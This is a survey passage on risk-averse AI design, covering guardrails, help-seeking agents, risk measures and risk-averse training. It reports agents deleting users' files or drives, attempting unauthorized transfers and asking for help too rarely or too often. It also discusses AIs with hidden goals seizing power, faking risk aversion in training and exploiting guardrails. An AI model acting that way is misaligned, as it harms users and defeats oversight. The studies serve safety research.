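Nobody can run this agent at scale, because it would have to update the weights of a vast, possibly infinite, set of world models and then find the policy that does best in its worst case across them. Cohen and Hutter describe it as tractable only when the set of models is very simple. Their performance theorem also doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach the performance it guarantees, so the agent could need the mentor for a very long time.

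### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. Suppose A, B and C, with the same weights as before, give an action a 0.1%, 1% and 60% chance of causing harm. The weighted average is 2.7%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% would allow the action, even though the risk would be 60% if C were right.

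The researchers prove two upper bounds on the true probability of harm. One applies when the data are independent samples from an unchanging source. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's predicted harm is at least as high as the true probability. In the example, the theory is C and the bound is 60%. The proof doesn't specify how much data is enough.

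The other bound holds even if the source of the data changes, as it does when an agent learns and acts differently. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by the kept theories is never below the true probability. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.005. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops C and reports 1%. With α = 0.01, it keeps C and reports 60%.

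Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on an agent that played ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with staying safe. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the results resembled those of a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. Planning for the worst case therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in this test.

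Even a guardrail given the true probability of harm allowed many deaths when its limit was 10% per action. Taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to a death 93% of the time. A limit on each action must therefore be far stricter than the risk the designer would accept over the agent's lifetime.

Keeping several theories may also help against tampering. One theory might predict that an alarm goes off when harm happens, and another that it goes off when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data. If the guardrail keeps both and counts tampering as harm, it can block the first attempt to disable the sensor. But Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to avoid excessive caution, how to estimate the weights of theories about the real world, and how to stop an agent from finding flaws in a learned guardrail.

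Bengio and other colleagues made this kind of check part of their Scientist AI proposal in 2025. A Scientist AI would have no goals. It would generate theories that explain the data and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about which theory is right. One proposed use is as a guardrail for AI systems that do pursue goals.

### Asking a person instead

When the guardrail blocked every machine, the game ended, but real systems can't always stop safely. Always choosing a familiar action also misses good opportunities. If the robot could ask its designer about the unfamiliar terrain, it could avoid the lava and still collect the gold.

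*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help an agent needs when some mistakes are irreparable. In each round, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its score is the probability of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe.

For any agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, there are problems on which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own safe action, so that an answer about one group gives no information about the others. The agent never asks about most of the groups, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and over enough rounds these risks add up to near certainty.

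Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar situations, so that applying advice from one situation to another at distance d adds at most L × d to the risk, for some constant L. A poisonous mushroom that looks just like an edible one would violate this assumption unless the agent's description of the mushrooms captured the difference.

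The agent weights the candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor's answers, and picks one at random by weight. It asks for help if the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a similar enough situation. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning. With n features describing each situation and T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe exceeds the agent's by at most

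T^(−1/(2n+1)),

and the share of rounds in which the agent asks is at most

T^(−1/(4n+2)).

Both approach zero, but very slowly when there are many features. Over a million rounds, the formula allows questions in 10% of rounds with one feature and 72% with ten. With ten features, reaching 10% would take 10⁴² rounds. These are upper limits, so an agent might ask less often in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a few questions will be enough for a realistic task.

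*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward and whose actions permanently change their situation. It proves that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in all problems of the earlier kind also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor in the long run. As before, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

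### Robots that ask when an instruction is ambiguous

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler rule on real robots. For example, a person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives a confidence for each. The system discards every option whose confidence is below a cutoff. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

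The researchers set the cutoff using 400 examples with known right answers. To succeed 85% of the time, they choose a cutoff that the model's confidence in the right option reaches in slightly more than 85% of the examples. This method, called conformal prediction, works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because a worse model leaves more options above the cutoff, which leads to more requests for help. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples and people answer the requests correctly.

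The robots often needed help. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, the robot succeeded 74% of the time with help and 38% without it, but it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. In an office kitchen, it succeeded 76% of the time with help and 51% without it, and it asked in 67% of the tasks. The guarantee limits how often the robot fails but not how bad the failures are, so heating the metal bowl counts the same as putting a bottle in the wrong bin.

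### What current models do when they don't know

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and takes the ones each model didn't answer correctly. It then reports the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). A low rate doesn't prove good judgment, because a model can lower its rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

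Agents that carry out tasks often guess too. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five essential details from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated person for them, but first had to notice that the details were missing. The table shows how often agents solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

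| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop looks so large partly because missing one detail was enough to fail a task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details and GPT-5.3-Codex about 14%. All three companies have since released newer models. Training can also improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved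 its questions on programming tasks.

Asking is most valuable before an irreversible action. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of the tasks they should refuse or ask about. They were no more careful with tasks that changed something, such as deleting a file, than with tasks that only produced a report.

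Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them. In 74% of the cases where a warning sign appeared during a task and the agent failed to hold back, the agent had already seen the sign. Better detection of uncertainty would not have been enough in those cases, because the agents already had the information.

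### Weighing the cost of a question

Agents can also ask too much. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one does D points of harm. An agent that is right with probability p should consult an expert who is right with probability a, at a cost of c points, if

(a − p)(1 + D) > c.

Whether the agent should ask for help depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on the agent's confidence. With p = 75%, a = 80% and c = 0.1, asking isn't worthwhile if a mistake is harmless, but it is if a mistake does 9 points of harm.

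In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven open-weight models make this comparison when mistakes carry no extra penalty (D = 0). Each model could answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert. At the highest penalty for asking, even a right answer from the expert scored −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer without help scored 0. The models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time.

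The models asked more often when they were less confident, but the value of the help had little effect on how often they asked. When asking was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the best strategy would have been to ask 42 to 72 percentage points more often, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a decrease of 4.3 points to an increase of 5.6. The models in Trinh and colleagues' tests asked too rarely, but they had to discover for themselves that they needed help. In the tests described here, every question came with an offer of help.

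The researchers then used a simple external rule to compare the expected scores and choose whose answer to use. In a test with eight models, the rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions. It worked at least as well with each model's average accuracy as with the model's confidence on each question, so the improvement came from correctly weighing the points that could be lost, not from identifying the questions the model would get wrong.

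## Penalizing variation in outcomes

Asking for help can't remove every risk. Suppose a delivery drone's shortcut saves ten minutes on 99 flights in 100 and causes a crash on the other. Nobody can tell the drone which flight will crash, because the risk comes from outcome variance, not estimation uncertainty. A designer who wants the drone to take the longer route needs a score that depends on the spread of outcomes as well as their average.

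### Four ways to score a gamble

Let Z be an action's result, with higher values better. The mean-variance score is

average of Z − λ × variance of Z.

Value at risk is the threshold that marks off the worst fraction α of results:

VaR_α = the smallest z for which the probability of Z ≤ z is at least α.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of that worst fraction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a form that is convenient for training:

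CVaR_α = the maximum over η of [ η − (average of max(0, η − Z)) / α ].

Exponential utility assigns each result the value −e^(−kZ), so a loss counts for more than an equal gain. A gamble is then worth as much as a sure result of

−(1/k) × log( average of e^(−kZ) ).

The table applies these scores to two pairs of actions, with λ = 0.25, α = 10% and k = 0.5.

| Score | Sure 0 | Even chance of 0 or 10 | Sure −3 | Even chance of −4 or 6 |
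|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Mean-variance | 0 | −1.25 | −3 | −5.25 |
| Value at risk | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| CVaR | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Exponential utility (equivalent sure result) | 0 | 1.37 | −3 | −2.63 |

The mean-variance score ranks a sure 0 above a gamble that pays 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. This violates dominance, the principle that an action whose results are never worse should not rank lower. The violation occurs because variance increases with deviations above the mean as well as below it. An even chance of 0 or X scores X/2 − X²/16, so the score falls as X rises above 4, and the gamble ranks below a sure 0 once X exceeds 8. In the second pair, the score ranks a sure loss of 3 above a gamble that gains 1 on average and at worst loses 4.

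The variance penalty works better when results follow a bell curve, because the mean-variance score with λ = k/2 then equals the sure result in the last row, and the two rules always agree. They disagree in the table because an even chance of two results is very different from a bell curve.

Ranking actions by CVaR can't produce the first mistake, since an action that never does worse can't have a lower average in its worst tenth. But the two actions tie, because the worst tenth of the gamble is all zeros and the chance of winning 10 doesn't count. Adding a small multiple of the overall average would break the tie. In the second pair, the sure loss of 3 still ranks higher unless α is above about 56%.

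Value at risk has the more dangerous flaw of ignoring how bad outcomes are beyond its threshold. An action that gains 10 points 95% of the time and loses 1,000 the other 5% has a 10% value at risk of +10, but its CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of outcomes, is −495.

Even CVaR can give very rare disasters too little weight. It is a form of worst-case planning, since it equals the lowest average an opponent could produce by making each result at most 1/α times as likely. With α = 10%, that limit is 10 times, so a one-in-a-million loss of 1,000 points lowers the score by only about 0.01. A much smaller α would give the loss more weight but would require far more data, because with α = 0.01%, only 10 of 100,000 simulated flights fall in the worst fraction.

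A designer can avoid choosing α by comparing whole distributions. One action has second-order dominance over another if its CVaR is at least as high for every α. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) built a statistical test on this idea and used it to compare how often language models drift from instructions or produce toxic text. But often neither action dominates, as with the sure loss of 3 and the gamble in the table.

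### Sequences of decisions

Variance penalties also cause problems when an agent makes several decisions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an agent that receives unexpectedly large rewards early on may later seek losses to keep the variance of its total reward small.

A scaled-up version of one of their examples shows how penalizing variance can make turning down free money after good luck the best plan. An agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal chance, and then someone offers it a free 10. Its score is its mean total minus a quarter of the variance. If it always accepts, its total is 10 or 20, for a score of 15 − 6.25 = 8.75. If it refuses the free 10 whenever it has already won 10, its total is always 10, for a score of 10.

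The agent also has a reason to abandon this plan once it has won the first 10. It then chooses between a sure 10 and a sure 0, and a fresh calculation favors the 10. This conflict between the original plan and the later choice is called time inconsistency. It invalidates the Bellman update used in reinforcement learning, which assumes that the value of a state does not depend on rewards already received.

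Finding the best plan is also NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof uses a puzzle known to be hard: splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Mannor and Tsitsiklis imagine a task that half the time ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent chooses whether to add or subtract each number in the list. The variance is zero only if this total is also 0, so an agent that can find a zero-variance plan can solve the puzzle.

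Their algorithms work when the rewards are small whole numbers. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the earlier literature as lacking an efficient approach to such problems.

Exponential utility avoids both problems. Because e^(−k(x+y)) = e^(−kx) × e^(−ky), past rewards multiply the utility of every remaining option by the same factor, which doesn't change how the options rank. The agent can therefore ignore the rewards it has already received and use a modified Bellman update.

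Another solution is a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR at every step instead of once to the total:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of [ r(s, a) + CVaR_α of V(s′) ].

This makes plans consistent, but the caution accumulates over the steps. Suppose each of ten independent steps gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 1 point otherwise. The total has a 10% CVaR of about 4.3. The nested version gives −10, the total if all ten steps lose, which has a one in ten billion chance. An agent using it would accept a sure loss of 9 to avoid a task that gains 8 on average.

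A designer can also leave the reward alone and limit how often costs get too high. Ordinary safe reinforcement learning limits the average cost, which allows rare extremes. A cost of 200 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest meets an average limit of 10. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require instead that

the probability of cost ≤ d is at least 1 − ε.

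With d = 10 and ε = 1%, this rules out the example. The algorithm estimates the relevant quantile of the cost from each batch of episodes and raises a penalty while the quantile is above d. The penalty tends to overshoot early in training and make the agent too cautious, so the algorithm lowers it faster than it raises it. In simulated tasks where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, the agents met the limit and earned more reward than those trained with competing methods.

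The proof that the algorithm finds the best policy assumes a strictly concave objective, which neural networks generally don't have. Like value at risk, the constraint doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% can be.

### Training language models on their worst outputs

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback updates a model on every answer in a batch. The paper's method also starts with every answer, so the model first learns what good answers look like. It then gradually drops the higher-scoring answers until it trains the model on only the lowest-scoring fraction.

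They tested it mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. Toxicity scores on difficult prompts also improved, and the researchers report better results over all prompts. However, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly from 44.3 to 47.4.

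Higher scores didn't always mean better writing. When one review opened by calling a television film horrendous and boring, the risk-averse model continued it by praising the film as a good comedy. A reward for positive sentiment encourages such contradictions, and training on the most negative cases strengthens that incentive.

Liu and colleagues used a 70-million-parameter model to compare training on the worst 10% of answers with training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. They also built a single model with an adjustable level of caution. The table gives average scores from automatic classifiers for the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher is better for the other two scores.

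| Training | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.40 | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.09 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Worst 10% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Adjustable | 0.11 | 0.08 | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

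Training on the worst 10% cut toxicity in the worst fifth of answers by almost two thirds and barely changed it in the broader group. The only sign of lower average quality was in the sentiment scores, where the broader average fell from 0.89 to 0.79. That drop may be chance, because the scores varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25. The adjustable model did about as well as separate models trained for each level of caution. Describing the desired level in the prompt worked much less well.

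Both studies measure something close to harm, but they rely on the reward model to determine which answers are worst. If the reward model scores a dangerous answer highly, that answer falls outside the worst tenth, and risk-averse training does nothing to discourage it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to exploit the scoring. A separate language model used as a judge gave similar rankings, but they did not use human raters.

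### How cautious current models are

Some language models have attitudes to risk even when nobody trains them to be cautious. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: flying a drone in wind, triaging patients and investing money. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels of caution. Comparing decisions made at the same danger rating separates a model that takes risks it has rated as high from one that rates the danger too low.

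Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The researchers excluded Grok 4 after seeing its results, which makes the perfect agreement among the other five weaker evidence. With all six models, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the other two was only 0.33.

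The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's, which Sun and colleagues attribute to alignment training. Sample size probably explains part of the difference. Six random draws from a bell curve span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and a hundred span about 5.

gHale (2026), in *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations*, a trade report on the research of Eric Jing Du, an engineer at the University of Florida and one of the study's authors, adds that experts who read unlabeled decision logs often misjudged how risk-taking a model was. Du also describes significant differences between models before and after training on human feedback. An operator who picks a model because its maker has a reputation for caution may therefore get a bold one.

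Ouyang and Yun examined 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8% fall in its risk appetite. They warn that this caution can lead to underinvestment.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that leading 2026 models were more consistent and closer to risk-neutral than older ones because they more often choose by calculating expected value. A model that chooses this way is easier to predict, but it will accept a small chance of disaster if the average gain is large enough.

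*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) shows that limited resources and pressure to survive can also make agents more or less willing to take risks than the people they work for would want. For example, an agent that will lose its budget tomorrow unless it doubles its money today has little to lose by betting everything.

### The case for risk-averse AI

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes risk aversion as a second line of defense in case an AI has goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to seize power because it has nothing to lose. Developers could change that by paying it to cooperate, but this would be too expensive if the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe in exchange for cooperating.

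Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to value their own resources with an exponential utility function, such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is wealth in dollars. No amount of wealth can raise this utility above 1. If the AI has a probability q of taking over and a probability p of receiving a promised payment x, and gets nothing otherwise, it cooperates when

p × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > q.

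With q = 50% and p = 51%, a payment of $394 is enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth about 10 cents a day. If the AI trusts the promise more, so that p = 90%, about $81 is enough. If p is lower than q, no payment works.

Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem. If the 0.01 in the formula were 1, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating.

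Forethought argues that these AIs could still do ambitious work, because the caution applies only to their own resources. Hedge funds, for example, use bonuses to make cautious traders take more risk with the fund's money. Under exponential utility, past gains don't change later choices, so trainers don't need to know how much wealth an AI thinks it has.

Forethought accepts the objection that the plan fails against an AI that is nearly certain it can take over, and hopes to use the cooperation of earlier, weaker AIs to make later ones safe. Critics in the online discussion *Risk averse AIs* debate whether risk aversion would remove useful warnings by preventing early, failed takeover attempts. One reply is that people would probably dismiss such an attempt as one company's isolated mistake.

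Risk aversion about goals is more dangerous than risk aversion about money. Forethought gives the example of an AI that cares only about human welfare and is highly averse to bad outcomes. It might refuse a plan that would almost certainly help people because it slightly raises the risk of a hellish future. In an extreme case, the AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

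Penalizing variance could also give an AI a motive to take control, since an AI in charge of the world would face fewer surprises and so less variance. Forethought calculates that slightly higher payments would outweigh this motive. The calculation assumes that the AI has roughly the intended utility function, which training may not produce.

Training an AI to be risk-averse would have to use small gambles, and nobody can safely test whether the caution it learns holds when it has a real chance to seize power. Thornley and MacAskill report that caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with enormous stakes. An AI with hidden goals might also fake risk aversion during training.

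In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instill a more general disposition. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if those descriptions were always in their prompts. The target was the exponential utility function above, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38.

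Training instilled the character in the two Gemma models almost as well as prompting did, but it worked less well in the two Qwen models on the standard test. When the question format changed, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on examples of risk-averse choices. For the Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well as character training.

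General knowledge scores hardly changed, but all four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a favorable gamble. All the choices were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would act with real money or power.

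## The same choice made under each rule

Suppose an AI agent has to free space on a company's server before the disk fills up. Ten reward models score each of its five possible actions. In the table, an action's estimated reward is the average of its ten scores, its spread is their standard deviation, and its reference probability is how often a trusted policy takes that action.

| Action | Reference probability | Estimated reward | Spread | True reward |
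|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Delete temporary files | 0.66 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B. Compress old logs | 0.30 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| C. Redesign how the server stores data | 0.038 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| D. Delete a folder that looks unused | 0.001 | 8 | 0.5 | −100 |
| E. Try an exotic hack | 0.001 | 12 | 5 | −50 |

C is unusual but sound. D's folder holds the only copy of the customer records, and all ten reward models wrongly treat it as unused. E corrupts part of the disk. The next table shows what each rule does, counting D and E as harm.

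| Rule | Actions taken | Average true reward | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | A 66%, B 30%, C 3.8% | 4.48 | 0.2% |
| Highest estimate | E | −50 | 100% |
| Lower confidence bound, λ = 1 or 2 | D | −100 | 100% |
| Best-of-10 | B 65%, C 32%, A 2% | 5.30 | 1.7% |
| Best-of-1,000 | E 63%, C 37% | −28.3 | 63% |
| Chi-squared limit, at most 10 times as likely | B 75%, C 24% | 5.25 | 1.5% |
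| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | B 60%, C 38% | 5.22 | 2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | C 90%, E 10% | 3.10 | 10% |
| Quantilizer on the lower bound, q = 0.1, λ = 2 | B 99%, D 1% | 4.45 | 1% |

Choosing by the lower confidence bound does worse here than choosing the highest estimate. At λ = 1, it selects D, whose bound is 7.5, instead of E, whose bound is 7. At λ = 2, it still selects D, whose bound is 7, and the next highest bound is B's, at 4. A larger λ can't help, because D has a higher estimate than A or B and a spread no wider than theirs. Shrinking the scores toward a prior also fails by selecting D. With a prior mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, D's score falls only to 7.8, while every other score falls below 6.

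If D isn't available, the rule picks E when λ is below 1.5, B when λ is between 1.5 and 4, and A when λ is above 4. It never picks C, the best action, because E ranks above C until λ reaches 3, and by then B ranks above both.

If the limit is strict enough, the rules that limit selection do slightly better than the reference policy and keep the chance of harm at or below 2%. But they are sensitive to their settings. A quantilizer with q = 0.039 would average 7.49, while one with q = 0.040 would include D and average 4.80. The designer can't know where that threshold is without knowing the true rewards.

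Quantilizing on the lower bound removes both E and C but leaves D at the top of the ranking, and the average reward falls slightly below the reference policy's. Without D, the combined rule would always choose B, earning a reward of 5.5 and causing no harm, while the ordinary quantilizer would average 6.28 with a 1% chance of choosing E. The combination is therefore worth the lower average reward if the designer fears uncertain actions like E more than confident errors like D.

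An agent could also go down the list from the highest estimate and ask a person about any action with a spread above 2. A competent person would reject E and approve C, and the agent would earn 9. If C weren't available, the agent would delete D's folder without asking.

### Confident errors

Coding agents have made mistakes much like D. In a handful of cases, GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model was trying to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes a developer who asked an agent to clear a project's cache and lost the contents of an entire drive.

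Neither account gives the model's confidence, so it is unclear whether an uncertainty penalty would have stopped these deletions. Sottiaux says the Codex cases mostly occurred when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox (a restriction that confines a program to part of the computer). A sandbox or a backup limits the damage regardless of how confident the agent is.

Training can make confident errors more common. If a developer trains a policy on the lower bound with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

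π_ref(a) × exp( (r̂(a) − λ × spread(a)) / β ).

With λ = 2, the trained agent chooses D 3.6% of the time at β = 1, 51% at β = 0.5 and 99.8% at β = 0.25. The penalty keeps the policy away from E, so the harmful behavior that remains is the kind the models agree on. Low disagreement after such training is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe.

### Unsafe fallbacks and uncounted harm

A cautious agent may reject every candidate, and the result then depends on its fallback. Suppose D isn't available and the agent requires a lower bound of at least 5 at λ = 2. No action qualifies, so the agent falls back to doing nothing, the disk fills up and the company's database stops taking orders. Doing nothing also has a true reward, so the designer has to check it like any other action.

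Uncertainty penalties also can't correct a score that leaves out something important. If the reward models had learned to predict only how much space an action would free, their predictions for D could be exactly right and D could still rank highly. The spread in those predictions would measure uncertainty only about the space freed, so the penalty wouldn't account for the customer records.

### What the agent never learns

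At λ = 2, the agent would choose B over C every time, giving up 3.5 points per job, even if none of the candidate actions were harmful. Experience with B makes B's estimate more accurate, but C's spread stays at 4 because the agent never tries it. If that spread came from a single trial and shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, five more trials of C would be enough for the agent to prefer it, even if B's spread were zero.

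Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the hot stove effect. A learner retries actions it overestimates and discovers the mistake, but it avoids actions it underestimates and so never finds out that it was wrong. Learning from experience is therefore biased against risky and novel alternatives, even if the learner doesn't dislike risk.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models many customers choosing between two products that each start with n reviews. Each customer sees all earlier reviews and picks the product with the higher lower confidence bound. The paper proves that if the products' true success rates differ by less than about 1/√n, the chance that nobody ever tries the better product again is at least about 1/√n, ignoring constant factors. With 100 initial reviews, that chance is on the order of 10%.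 The loss then grows in proportion to the number of customers.

This holds for any level of pessimism, as long as there are enough initial reviews for the margins to be reasonably narrow. Customers who choose by the plain average face the same lower limit on the chance of failure, so removing the penalty would not solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) finds that such failures remain typical even when each customer chooses several times, for any fixed number of choices.

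A small share of optimists, customers who choose by an upper confidence bound, can prevent most of the loss. They keep testing the neglected product, and everyone else learns from their reviews. Increasing a parameter that widens the optimists' margins shrinks the remaining loss per customer exponentially.

That remedy assumes a bad trial does little harm. With a margin of one spread, an optimistic agent on the server would value E at 17 and C at 13, so it would try E first. It would lose 55.5 points compared with choosing B, and would have to use C in place of B 16 times to make up the loss. Later gains can't repair irreversible harm, so exploration needs its own limit on harm, such as a test server or a person who approves the trial.

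### Cooling systems that use these penalties

The most detailed account of an uncertainty penalty in a working system comes from Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane let an agent control the cooling plants of a university and a large commercial building. Every five minutes, the agent did the following:

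1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed fixed rules about the equipment.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on quantities such as water temperature.
3. The agent discarded any combination whose predicted effect, plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions, exceeded a limit.
4. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest value of predicted energy use plus one standard deviation.
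5. In 5% of cases it explored, subtracting the standard deviation instead of adding it and choosing at random with a preference for promising settings.
6. If no combination survived, it handed control back to the building's old rule-based controller.

In three-month tests, the agent used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the limits about as often as the old controller. The researchers didn't have time to test the system without its penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the savings. A margin of one standard deviation is far narrower than a guarantee would require. With 100,000 actions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula that Chen and colleagues use for independent noise gives a margin of 5.6 standard errors.

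The project had several of the problems in the disk-space example. The old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so its logs contained little information about alternatives. Networks trained on those logs often predicted energy use from the weather and other conditions, and their predictions didn't depend on the agent's settings. They were accurate on past data but useless for choosing settings. If this is true of all ten networks, the spread of their predictions is the same for every combination of settings, so the penalty can't change the ranking.

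The researchers discovered this by testing whether the networks had learned relationships that engineers already knew, such as the extra energy that two chillers use when one is enough. They fixed part of the problem by giving the networks fewer inputs. To teach the networks the effect of the water pumps, they trained only on data from the new agent, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. A pessimistic rule needs varied data to measure uncertainty properly, and here that data came from exploration.

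Building managers also couldn't write down every constraint in advance, though they could recognize an unacceptable situation when they saw one. The final system had 59 constraints on settings and 24 on their effects, and these sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action. The agent could then fall back on a controller that had already been running the building. Few agents that work with files or websites have such a well-tested fallback.

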